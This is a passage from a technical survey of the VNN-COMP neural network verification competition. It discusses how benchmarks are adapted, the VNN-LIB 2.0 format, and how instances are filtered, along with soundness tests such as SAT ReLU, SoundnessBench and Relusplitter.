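The same formula shows why the number of varying inputs matters. In the MNIST example, if only 16 pixels can vary and their weights are of average size, the sum over $S$ is about 0.24. Even if each of these pixels changed by the full range from black to white, $z$ would stay above 0.25 and the neuron would remain stable.

When a network has few inputs, a tool can also split their ranges. Halving each range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs and about $10^{236}$ for 784.

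Apart from Yolo, four benchmarks in the 2025 list have networks with more than ten million parameters: VGGNet16, cGAN, the two-level lattice networks and NN4Sys. A cGAN property has five inputs, a lattice network has two, and an NN4Sys property has between 1 and 308. Of these benchmarks, only VGGNet16 combines a very large network with a large number of varying inputs, and in some of its properties only one pixel varies.

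The vision transformers have roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the largest cGAN network, but all 3,072 values of the input photograph can vary. They also contain softmax and products of neuron values, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. Participants put cGAN in the regular track in 2024 and 2025 and the transformers in the extended track, so the number of parameters evidently did not determine which benchmarks they avoided.

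#### Training

Two networks of the same size can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, depending on how they were trained. According to Müller and colleagues, training the 2022 residual networks only for good bounds made them inaccurate, and so easy to verify that even interval bounds were enough, while training only against attacks made them unverifiable. The α,β-CROWN team therefore combined the two methods, with 95% or 99% of the weight on good bounds.

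The team's two smallest CIFAR-100 networks received the same mix and are both listed with 55,460 ReLUs, but one has nearly twice as many parameters as the other. The team tested them with $\epsilon$ at 1/255. On the smaller network, 37.9% of images withstood an attack and plain CROWN proved 20.1%, which left 17.8% undecided. The larger network was easier for this simple method, with 40.4% of images withstanding an attack, 29.1% proved and 11.3% undecided.

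A benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for 2026 gives a more direct comparison. He trained image classifiers to be provably robust, each in a standard and a wider version, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

| Dataset and distance | Accuracy, standard width | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
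|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The wider network more than doubled the timeouts in the first row and increased them by 70% in the third, but it made no difference in the second.

Training had a larger effect. The two standard CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, but verification timed out only a fifth as often on the one trained for the larger distance, even though it was tested against changes four times as large. This is partly because that network misclassifies more images, which need no proof. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate is 7.9% for the network trained for the smaller distance and 2.3% for the other, still more than a threefold difference. The remaining gap is probably because training for a larger distance regularises the network more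 strongly, pushing it toward simpler behaviour around each image.

Brix and colleagues had made the same point about the first three editions. Their list of unsolved problems begins with relatively small, weakly regularised networks, which need extremely precise analysis and could still be intractable. Most of the competition's networks up to 2022 were trained without regard to later verification, so benchmarks with small networks were not necessarily easy.

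## How are real systems changed to fit the competition?

Proposers often have to alter a system to make it a benchmark, because the competition accepts only certain files and most tools accept only certain kinds of network. Some alterations keep the original network intact inside a larger one, so a proof still applies to the original. Others replace it with a simpler network, and a proof about the replacement does not directly apply to the original.

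### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could express

Until 2026 proposers wrote their properties in VNN-LIB 1.0, in which a property consisted of simple conditions on the inputs and outputs of one network, joined by "and" and "or". That is enough for local robustness, for the ACAS Xu properties, and for a property that covers several separate boxes of inputs. It leaves out:

- comparisons between two networks, or between two runs of the same network
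- conditions on neurons inside the network
- functions such as sine and cosine
- in practice, conditions that relate an output to an input, such as "the output is within 0.1 of twice the input"

Monotonicity over a whole range means that the larger of any two inputs gives the larger output, so checking it takes two runs of the network. To check properties like this, proposers merged several networks, or copies of one network, into a single ONNX file, according to Roy and colleagues. Users of CAISAR, a platform for specifying and checking AI systems, could write properties of several networks at once, but before CAISAR 2.0 the platform could not translate them into queries for verifiers.

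Published accounts differ on whether VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. They probably differ because nobody had formally defined the syntax and each team wrote its own program to read the files. Anyone proposing a benchmark could rely only on syntax that most of those programs accepted.

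The table summarises six benchmarks that their proposers adapted. The last column gives the number of tools whose teams listed each benchmark in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Alteration | Is the original network still there? | Tools in 2025, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | Inputs carried through to the output | Yes | 6 |
| ml4acopf | Power-flow checks added after the network | Yes | 4 |
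| cGAN | Image generator joined to a discriminator | Yes | 5 |
| NN4Sys | Tree of index networks replaced with one network | Probably not | 7 |
| ViT | Few layers, different normalisation | No | 2 |
| Yolo | Much smaller backbone | No | 2 |

### Adding to a network without changing it

#### LinearizeNN

Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak had approximated a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region. They wanted to prove that the network $f$ stays close to each linear model throughout that model's region:

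$$Ax + b + l \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u.$$

Here $Ax+b$ is the linear model, and $l$ and $u$ are the permitted errors below and above it. The limits on the output depend on the input, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not handle.

A made-up controller with one input shows the problem and the solution. Let $x$ run from 0 to 2, and let

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - 0.5\max(0, x-1).$$

The linear model is $0.75x + 0.125$, and the permitted error is 0.15 in either direction.

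| $x$ | Network | Linear model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.625 | −0.125 |

The network is linear between these points, so the difference never exceeds 0.125 and the property is true. But no pair of fixed limits on the output can express this property, because the output must be at most 0.275 when $x$ is 0 and at least 1.475 when $x$ is 2.

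Arjomandbigdeli and Bak added a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the network unchanged, and then a linear layer that combines them with the output. In the example, the enlarged network computes

$$g(x) = f(x) - 0.75x - 0.125,$$

and the property becomes $-0.15 \le g(x) \le 0.15$, with ordinary fixed limits. The file then describes the violation in one line:

```
(assert (or (<= Y0 -0.15) (>= Y0 0.15)))
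```

Because $g$ differs from $f$ by a known linear function, a proof about $g$ is also a proof about $f$. But the workaround makes verification harder. Suppose a tool bounds $f$ between 0 and 1.5 and the linear model between 0.125 and 1.625. Without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same $x$, it can only bound $g$ between −1.625 and 1.375, which is far too loose. Splitting the range at $x = 1$ and using linear bounds on each half solves the example exactly.

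The benchmark also keeps a substitution from earlier research, in which an image generator replaces the real controller's camera. The generator forms the first part of the benchmark's network. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the surroundings. As with the slanted digits, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

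#### ml4acopf

Power companies repeatedly solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. The ml4acopf networks predict the solution from the demand for electricity, and the proposers wanted to know how badly a prediction could break the rules of the grid. They check four kinds of rule:

- The power at each point in the network balances.
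- No line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Each voltage stays within its range.

The flow along a power line depends on sines and cosines of voltage angles, which VNN-LIB could not express. The proposers therefore attached a second component that calculates how much each prediction violates each rule. If a line's limit is 100 megawatts and the predicted flow is 103, the component outputs 3, and the property sets a fixed maximum for this number.

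The predictor consists only of ReLUs and matrix multiplications, and the alteration leaves it unchanged, so a proof applies to the predictor as long as the added formulas are right. However, the workaround moved the difficult functions from the property into the network, so every tool now has to bound sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. In 2023, ml4acopf's first year, only the α,β-CROWN and Marabou teams listed it. The α,β-CROWN team had just extended its branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, and named ml4acopf as an example of what this made possible.

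The proposers acknowledge that they also simplified the allowed changes in demand, which do not exactly match physical laws. A counterexample may therefore involve a pattern of demand that could not occur.

#### Two-level lattice networks

Limited tool support can force a change to the network even when the property fits the format. James Ferlez's two-level lattice networks naturally have several parallel paths, which he stacked into ordinary layers because many tools accepted only fully connected networks. The resulting network computes the same function, but much of its parameter count comes from the stacking.

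### Using one network to judge another

The cGAN benchmark uses a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator that produces images to match specified conditions and a discriminator that learns to evaluate them. The generator produces a view from a car, showing another vehicle at a specified distance. Four other inputs vary the surroundings.

Ideally, a tool would prove that the vehicle in the generated picture is at the requested distance. Nobody has a formula for that, so Feiyang Cai and colleagues at Stony Brook University connected the generator's output to the discriminator, which estimates the distance from the picture. The tool must prove that this estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of requested distances. For example, if the requests are between 19 and 21 metres, the estimates might have to be between 18 and 22 metres.

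Joining the networks also makes the problem much smaller. A 64-by-64-pixel picture has at least 4,096 values, but the combined network produces the picture as an intermediate result, and only the generator's five inputs vary.

A proof establishes that the generator and the discriminator agree. If the generator drew a vehicle at 25 metres when asked for 20, and the discriminator also estimated 20, the property would still hold. Such shared errors are plausible because the two networks learned from each other. A separately trained distance estimator would make the same proof more convincing, though the estimator could also be wrong.

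### Replacing the network

#### NN4Sys

Some of the NN4Sys networks predict where a database record is stored. In the original design, called a *learned index*, these networks form a tree, and the first network's prediction selects the network in the next stage that makes the final prediction.

Choosing between networks is awkward for a verifier. Suppose one network handles keys up to 1,000 and another handles the rest. The predicted position can jump at the boundary, and a tool that checks a range of keys around 1,000 has to analyze both networks. With hundreds of networks and a learned rule for choosing among them, the tool also has to work out which networks the keys in that range can be sent to. The α,β-CROWN team and its collaborators at Northeastern University call this switching inconvenient or unsupported, and they submitted a single larger network instead.

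In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, the proposers say that they merged the networks into one because the original features were hard to express. In the 2025 report, they say that they trained one larger network because the original structures were hard to verify. A merged network could compute exactly the same function as the tree, but a newly trained one will make different errors. The 2025 account is more specific about how they produced the network, so the proofs probably don't apply to the tree.

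Slides for *NN4SysBench*, the wider collection behind the benchmark, show neural networks that control how fast computers send data, with properties that cover several time steps. The competition's version has database and video-streaming networks but none that control sending speed.

#### ViT

The α,β-CROWN team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow because full-sized ones are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other has three. Both have three attention heads, which combine information from different patches of the image. The two models correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

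The team also replaced *layer normalisation*, which transformers normally use, with *batch normalisation*. Both rescale the values inside a network. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the current values and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation both depend on the input, so a tool has to bound a division by a quantity that varies. After training, batch normalisation instead uses a stored mean and standard deviation. These are constants, so the operation is linear and adds no looseness to the bounds.

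Layer normalisation cancels any overall scaling, so it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Batch normalisation with a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 also turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1), but it turns (2, 6) into (0, 4). Because the two operations can give different results, the team had to train new networks with batch normalisation, and a proof about one of them does not apply to a transformer with the usual layer normalisation.

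Even with these changes, only the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams listed the benchmark in 2025.

#### Yolo

The object detector YOLOv2 finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. Most of its computation happens in its *backbone*, the layers that extract features from the image. For the competition, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the backbone with a much smaller network. The detector outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 boxes in all, with 25 numbers per box for its position, confidence and class.

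The property holds if, for every permitted change to the picture, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A counterexample must therefore make all 845 boxes fail at once. A detector could satisfy the property and still report objects that are not there.

The proposers call the benchmark a "concrete step" toward verifying complex perception tasks. They argue that even a simplified detector has the features that make detection difficult, such as many outputs and reasoning about positions. That is a good reason to include the benchmark in a contest between tools, but verifying the simplified detector is not evidence that any detector in use is robust.

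### What a proof about the altered network establishes

For a replaced network, the missing step is a limit on how far the substitute's output can differ from the original's. Suppose a tool proves that the single index network is never more than 100 places off, and somebody also proves that the tree's prediction never differs from that network's by more than 20. Then the tree is never more than 120 places off. For a classifier, if each score differs by at most $\delta$ between the two networks, the original picks the same class as the substitute whenever the substitute's top score leads every other score by more than $2\delta$.

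NN4Sys, ViT and Yolo come with no such limit, and one would be hard to obtain. Proving that two networks stay close for every permitted input requires analysing the original network over all those inputs, which the substitution was meant to avoid. Counterexamples are easier to transfer, because anyone with the original index can look up the same key and see whether the error is as large there.

Even when the benchmark contains the exact network, a system's safety depends on more than the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* divides the argument into three steps. Write $e$ for the code that turns a real situation into numbers for the network $f$, $u$ for the code that interprets the network's output, and $s$ for the program that uses the result. One then has to prove:

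1. $\Xi(f)$: the network has its property.
2. $\Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$ for every network $g$: with its input and output code attached, any network with that property behaves correctly on real situations.
3. $\Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$ for every component $h$: any program built around a component that behaves correctly is itself correct.

The competition tests only the first step. The second can fail for simple reasons. For example, if a system encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a property usually allows any value between them, because listing the allowed values separately means verification takes much more computation. A tool may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which no real situation produces.

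A running program can also behave differently from the network described in its ONNX file. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the sum rounds to 100 million. Subtracting 100 million from 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. An ONNX file does not fix the order of such operations, and different hardware and software may use different orders. Jia and Rinard developed a method to search for inputs that violate a property in rounded arithmetic after a verifier has proved it for real numbers.

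Rounding has affected the competition's results. In earlier editions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample's input to meet its conditions exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise tools that had answered UNSAT.

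Roy and colleagues object specifically to merged files. When proposers combine networks to fit VNN-LIB 1.0, the tool verifies a file that the system does not run. For a benchmark such as LinearizeNN this is a fairly mild problem, because the added layers do not alter the controller and anyone can inspect them. The objection is much stronger for ViT and Yolo, where the file does not contain the network that people normally use. Their proposers do not claim to have verified those systems, and a contest between tools can be informative without certifying anything. The danger is that someone will cite a result on the Yolo benchmark as though it applied to YOLOv2.

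### VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia circulated plans for a new version of VNNLIB in July 2025, in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025). He credited much of the work to two master's students, assisted by the Italian team behind the original format. He announced the finished standard that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), and the competition adopted it in 2026.

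A VNN-LIB 2.0 file begins by declaring each network and the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. It can declare several networks, give each one several inputs and outputs, and refer to values in hidden layers. Two networks can be *equal*, meaning that they are the same file, or *isomorphic*, meaning that they have the same structure but different weights, as the 45 ACAS Xu networks do. A comparison of two of them could look like this:

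```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,5]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,5]))
(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (> B[0,0] (+ D[0,0] 0.1)))
```

With a version line at the top and four more equalities for the other inputs, this becomes a complete query for a flight situation in which the first network's "clear of conflict" score exceeds the second's by more than 0.1. Nobody has to merge the networks, so the tool reads the same files that the system runs. The tool also has the information that the two networks are related, so it can reuse results from one when it bounds the other.

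The new format removes some of the reasons for altering systems. The LinearizeNN property no longer needs a skip connection, since a file can compare an output directly with an arithmetic expression in the inputs. The power-grid benchmark still needs its extra component, because the format allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication in these expressions. The format also doesn't remove the reason for simplifying ViT and Yolo, which their proposers did to make verification feasible.

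VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets an author specify whether a tool must respect rounding. Declaring numbers as `float32` requires the tool to do so. Declaring them as `real` permits it to ignore rounding, though the proof may then not hold on an actual computer. Roy and colleagues included `real` so that existing tools could still take part.

Four benchmarks in 2026 existed only in the new format. Their proposers have not yet supplied descriptions, so the names are the main guide to their content:

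- **isomorphic_acasxu** presumably compares ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure. Ladner and colleagues count 50 networks, more than the original 45, so some may be altered copies.
- **monotonic_acasxu** presumably checks whether an output rises or falls steadily with an input, which takes two runs of one network.
- **adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear** probably has conditions that multiply variables together.
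- **smart_turn_multimodal** probably has several inputs of different kinds.

Each of the four benchmarks has 50 instances, with about 100 seconds per instance. All four were in the extended track, where only six of the 13 tools have a score. α,β-CROWN earned the maximum of 600 points on that track's six benchmarks. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu comparisons and scored 158 of a possible 200, so support for the new features was not limited to the top three tools.

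All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both formats, and tools could use version 1.0 when they did not support something in version 2.0. None of the properties in the main ranking therefore depended on features added in version 2.0. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

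## How are instances chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard?

Many proposers run a quick attack and a quick proof method on candidate instances and drop any that either one solves. The organisers ask for benchmarks on which at least one tool can solve some instances but not every tool can solve them all, as Li and Nguyen note in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025).

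The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the choice of instances affects the gaps between scores. Suppose every tool solves the same 90 of a benchmark's 100 instances, and one tool also solves the other ten. That tool scores 100 and the others score 90. If the proposer had left out the 90 easy instances, the others would have scored 0.

The table uses the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues. The three middle columns are α,β-CROWN's results, because it settled the most instances overall.

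| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Violated | Unsettled | Tools that settled all, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 62 | 39 | 23 | 0 | 6 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 | 1 |
| SoundnessBench | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
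| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 0 |
| CORA | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 | 0 |
| Relusplitter | 220 | 151 | 20 | 49 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| ViT | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

LinearizeNN and the Collins Aerospace maintenance networks distinguished only one tool from the rest. ACAS Xu was little better at distinguishing tools, since two more tools settled 185 and 183 of its 186 instances. Most of the unsettled instances are in ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose proposers filtered the instances, and in Relusplitter, whose proposers deliberately made them harder.

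### Filtering with an attack and a quick proof

For the ViT benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team started from the CIFAR-10 test images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255. It dropped every image for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a violation, and every image that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each of the two networks.

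Such a filter can discard most of the data. On the smaller of the two CIFAR-100 networks compared earlier, it would have kept only the 17.8% of test images left undecided. A score on the filtered set is therefore not a robustness rate. For example, α,β-CROWN proves 125 of the 200 ViT instances, but this doesn't mean the networks are robust on 62.5% of photographs.

For CIFAR-100, the same team dropped the images that plain CROWN could prove robust but kept some with known violations, around 18% of the set, to help catch unsound tools. It filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way.

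Other proposers adjust the property instead of discarding images. The ml4acopf team adjusted the violation threshold and the permitted change in electricity demand until a simple PGD attack no longer found a violation easily. In 2021, the OVAL team set a separate $\epsilon$ for each image for a similar purpose.

Filtering out the instances that CROWN can prove removes the cases that suit bound propagation, so the results give less information about weaker tools. CORA proved none of the 400 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances in 2025. Without the easy images, we can't tell whether CORA is unable to prove anything about these networks or would handle those images as well as any other tool.

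### Why a benchmark needs violated properties

A worse side effect of removing violated cases is that wrong UNSAT answers can go undetected, because the competition usually discovers them only when another tool produces a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's proofs for ViT in 2023 were unsound and covered every instance, but no participant found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team now warns in its description of ViT that the filtered set may not reveal soundness problems.

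Keeping instances with violations in a benchmark helps expose incorrect claims of proof. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV reported 190 of the 200 instances as proved, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two tools' answers must conflict on at least 19. One of NNV's methods uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. On Yolo, NNV reported 71 of 72 instances as proved, ten more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a violation there, so there are no counterexamples to check the extra ten against.

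The official scoring didn't reveal the conflict even on CIFAR-100. Because rounding can differ between machines, the organisers counted the 2025 results twice. The official count required a violation when they reran the counterexample on the evaluation machine. The second count allowed the counterexample to fall short of a violation by up to one millionth. NNV came first on CIFAR-100 in the official count but had 19 wrong answers in the second. Apparently, α,β-CROWN kept its points for borderline counterexamples in the official count, but those counterexamples weren't used to mark NNV's answers wrong.

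A benchmark with few violated properties can fail to expose unsound UNSAT answers, as SobolBox's results show. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and can answer UNSAT when it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. Using the same method on both benchmarks, it got full marks on LinearizeNN, where 59 of the 60 properties are true. On safeNLP, where most properties are false, it had 795 proofs in the official count, but the second count reclassified 382 of them as wrong.

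Across the regular track in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found violations of 1,082, so about 42% of the instances it settled were SAT. SafeNLP supplied 647 of those violations, and without that benchmark only 29% of the settled instances were SAT. On NN4Sys, a program that always answered UNSAT would have received full marks.

### SAT ReLU: logic puzzles with known answers

One remedy is to build instances whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logic formulas and turned each into a ReLU network. Fifty of the formulas can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false to their variables, and the other 50 cannot. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

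Here is a tiny version, using one encoding that fits his description. Let $a$ and $b$ be inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the formula

$$(a \lor b) \land (a \lor \lnot b) \land (\lnot a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b).$$

Each clause becomes one ReLU that outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For these four clauses the ReLUs are

$$\max(0, 1-a-b),\quad \max(0, b-a),\quad \max(0, a-b),\quad \max(0, a+b-1).$$

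The first output of the network, $y_1$, is 1 minus their sum, so for true-or-false inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values in between, which have no meaning in logic. The second output detects them:

$$y_2 = \sum_{x \in \{a,b\}} \big[\max(0,x) - \max(0,2x-1)\big].$$

Each term is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must have $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$.

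| $a$ | $b$ | $y_1$ with the first three clauses | $y_1$ with all four | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three clauses, setting both variables to true is a counterexample, so the instance is SAT. The fourth clause excludes that assignment and makes the instance UNSAT. The last row shows why $y_2$ is needed. Without it, a tool could "satisfy" an unsatisfiable formula by setting both variables to one half.

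α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA settled all 100 instances in 2025. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only nine of the 50 true properties, which is a reminder of how different the two tasks are. A violation needs one good assignment, whereas a proof has to exclude all of them, and 100 variables have about $10^{30}$. SobolBox found ten violations and had 33 answers rejected.

Every network in SAT ReLU is fully connected with one hidden layer, so a tool could pass this test for bugs despite a serious error in how it handles convolution, pooling or attention.

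### SoundnessBench: hiding the counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues wanted known answers for a wider range of networks. Two of them, Huan Zhang and Keyi Shen, were on the α,β-CROWN team in 2025. They trained networks to misclassify particular inputs that attacks would have trouble finding, in these steps:

1. **Make up the data.** For each network they drew 20 random points with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and gave each a random label, 0 or 1.
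2. **Choose the hiding places.** For ten of the points they picked a counterexample near a corner of the permitted box, with every input changed by at least 98% of the allowed distance $\epsilon$.
3. **Train for two conflicting goals.** One part of the training objective pushes the network to misclassify each chosen counterexample, but by a small margin, because a large margin makes it easier to find. The other part is adversarial training, which attacks the network repeatedly and teaches it to resist. To keep it from forgetting old attacks while learning new ones, they trained on the attacks from the latest 300 rounds together.
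4. **Check that the counterexamples are hidden.** They attacked every instance with PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, and with AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks. They kept a planted instance only if all of these failed.

Of 260 planted counterexamples on 26 networks, 206 remained after the last step. They lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. On the two networks where the team measured the distance, it averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, compared with permitted changes of 0.5 and 0.2.

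Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers for up to 100 seconds per instance and found false proofs from three:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** made false claims on two networks with average pooling. For one of them, both tools "proved" all nine planted instances when they split on neurons. Both tools relied on auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds, which assumed that the pooling window always moved by its own width. When a network moved the window by a different step, the library silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the error with the help of the test cases.
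- **Marabou's 2023 version** "proved" 19 of 20 planted instances on vision transformers and all ten on one network with tanh. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, though neither supported the transformers. No tool made a false claim on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU networks with ordinary convolutions.

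The competition's cross-checking depends on tools making different mistakes, but two of the strongest tools had the same bug because they shared a library. If both had reported the same false proof, their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

In the original study, half of the points had no planted counterexample, so developers couldn't assume that every instance was violated. The version used in 2025 dropped this safeguard. Its instances were all SAT, so a team could avoid having its verifier exposed as unsound by never answering UNSAT.

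α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, and CORA claimed 18 proofs and found none. In the official count the false proofs *earned points*, giving NeuralSAT a score of 84 and CORA 36 on a benchmark meant to expose exactly this error. The second count treated them as wrong and gave both tools 0. Counterexamples so close to the boundary are probably especially vulnerable to rounding, so the property that made them hard to find also made them hard to use as evidence.

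Kaulen and colleagues suggested exploring whether to use the known answers directly in such cases, which would avoid the problem. A longer-term goal is to require a checkable proof with every UNSAT answer. The 2026 version of the benchmark has 60 instances on two networks, and its description no longer states that all of them are SAT.

### Relusplitter: making old instances harder

Li and Nguyen complain that many benchmarks have become trivial while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Retraining a network can produce an instance of intermediate difficulty, but it takes computing power and training data, and the correct answer for the new instance is often unknown. Relusplitter instead rewrites an existing network into a larger one that computes the same function, so any known answer still holds. If a verifier finds a genuine violation in the original network but reports that the rewritten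 one satisfies the property, the verifier has a bug.

The program first computes bounds on each neuron and by default selects ReLUs that are always active, because these add no difficulty for a verifier. It replaces each one with two unstable ReLUs that meet at a split point ($\tau$ in the identity given earlier) and adds a third ReLU in the next layer to recombine them. In the paper's small example, splitting one neuron raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four and the maximum number of cases from four to 16.

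Convolutional layers are harder to split because all the outputs of a filter share one offset, so a single split point rarely makes all of them unstable. Relusplitter therefore looks for the split point that makes the most outputs unstable.

Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on rewritten versions of old competition benchmarks. On the fully connected MNIST networks, the verifiers took on average more than five times as long as on the originals. Some Oval21 and SRI ResNet instances that had taken less than 120 seconds were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds.

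In the 2025 competition, a mix of original and rewritten instances produced widely different results across tools. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances, PyRAT 77, nnenum 24, CORA 6 and NNV 4. NeuralSAT, which comes from the same group as the benchmark, has no result on it.

The difficulty Relusplitter adds is somewhat artificial. The weights of the two replacement ReLUs are exact negative multiples of each other, a pattern that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. A tool could search for such pairs and merge them, making the instance about as easy as the original. A good result on Relusplitter could then reflect this merging rather than any improvement in verifying ordinary networks.

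### How much can a minimal tool solve?

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, the minimal PGD-and-CROWN tool mentioned earlier, partly to find out which benchmarks had become too easy. If a tool that never splits a problem into cases settles nearly every instance of a benchmark, he argues, the benchmark has little value for measuring further progress. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the regular track, which had 3,373 instances and a maximum score of 2,400:

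| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Instances solved | 1,551 (46%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Violations found | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Properties proved | 544 | 1,982 |
| Score | 665.3 (28%) | 2,344.0 (98%) |

Almost half of the instances needed no branching. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and finished ninth of 13 tools, ahead of nnenum, which uses much more elaborate methods. But α,β-CROWN could solve at least 1,613 instances (48% of the track) that SuperSimple could not, so the track as a whole still separated a basic tool from the best one.

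Most of that separation came from proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Violated instances are therefore mostly poor at ranking sound tools unless someone makes the counterexamples hard to find, though they are valuable for catching unsound tools.

SuperSimple's share of the points is much lower than its share of the instances, probably mainly because benchmarks count equally and its successes were concentrated in a few large ones, such as safeNLP, where most properties were false in 2025. It also lost points for 14 wrong answers.

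The top of the scale is getting crowded. α,β-CROWN left only 209 instances unsolved, and Vibecheck, the runner-up, left 265.

### Choosing instances by one tool's running time

Kaulen's other contribution in 2026, the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, was aimed at that end. It draws on the α,β-CROWN runs described earlier on his six provably robust image classifiers, in which 2,994 of 60,000 checks hit the limit of 1,000 seconds. Kaulen sorted the checks by running time and drew ten per network:

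| α,β-CROWN's running time | Drawn per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts were 5% of the checks but make up 30% of the benchmark. The competition allows six hours for the 60 instances, an average of 360 seconds each, which is much less than Kaulen's limit. With the same settings, similar hardware and equal time limits, α,β-CROWN should solve between 24 and 42 of them, which leaves room for improvement without making the benchmark too hard.

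However, choosing instances because one tool fails on them can distort a comparison. Suppose tools A and B each solve 80 of 100 properties, 70 of them in common. Each solves ten that the other can't, and neither solves the remaining ten. On a benchmark made from A's 20 failures, B solves ten and A solves none. A benchmark made from B's failures reverses the result, although the tools solve equally many properties in the full set.

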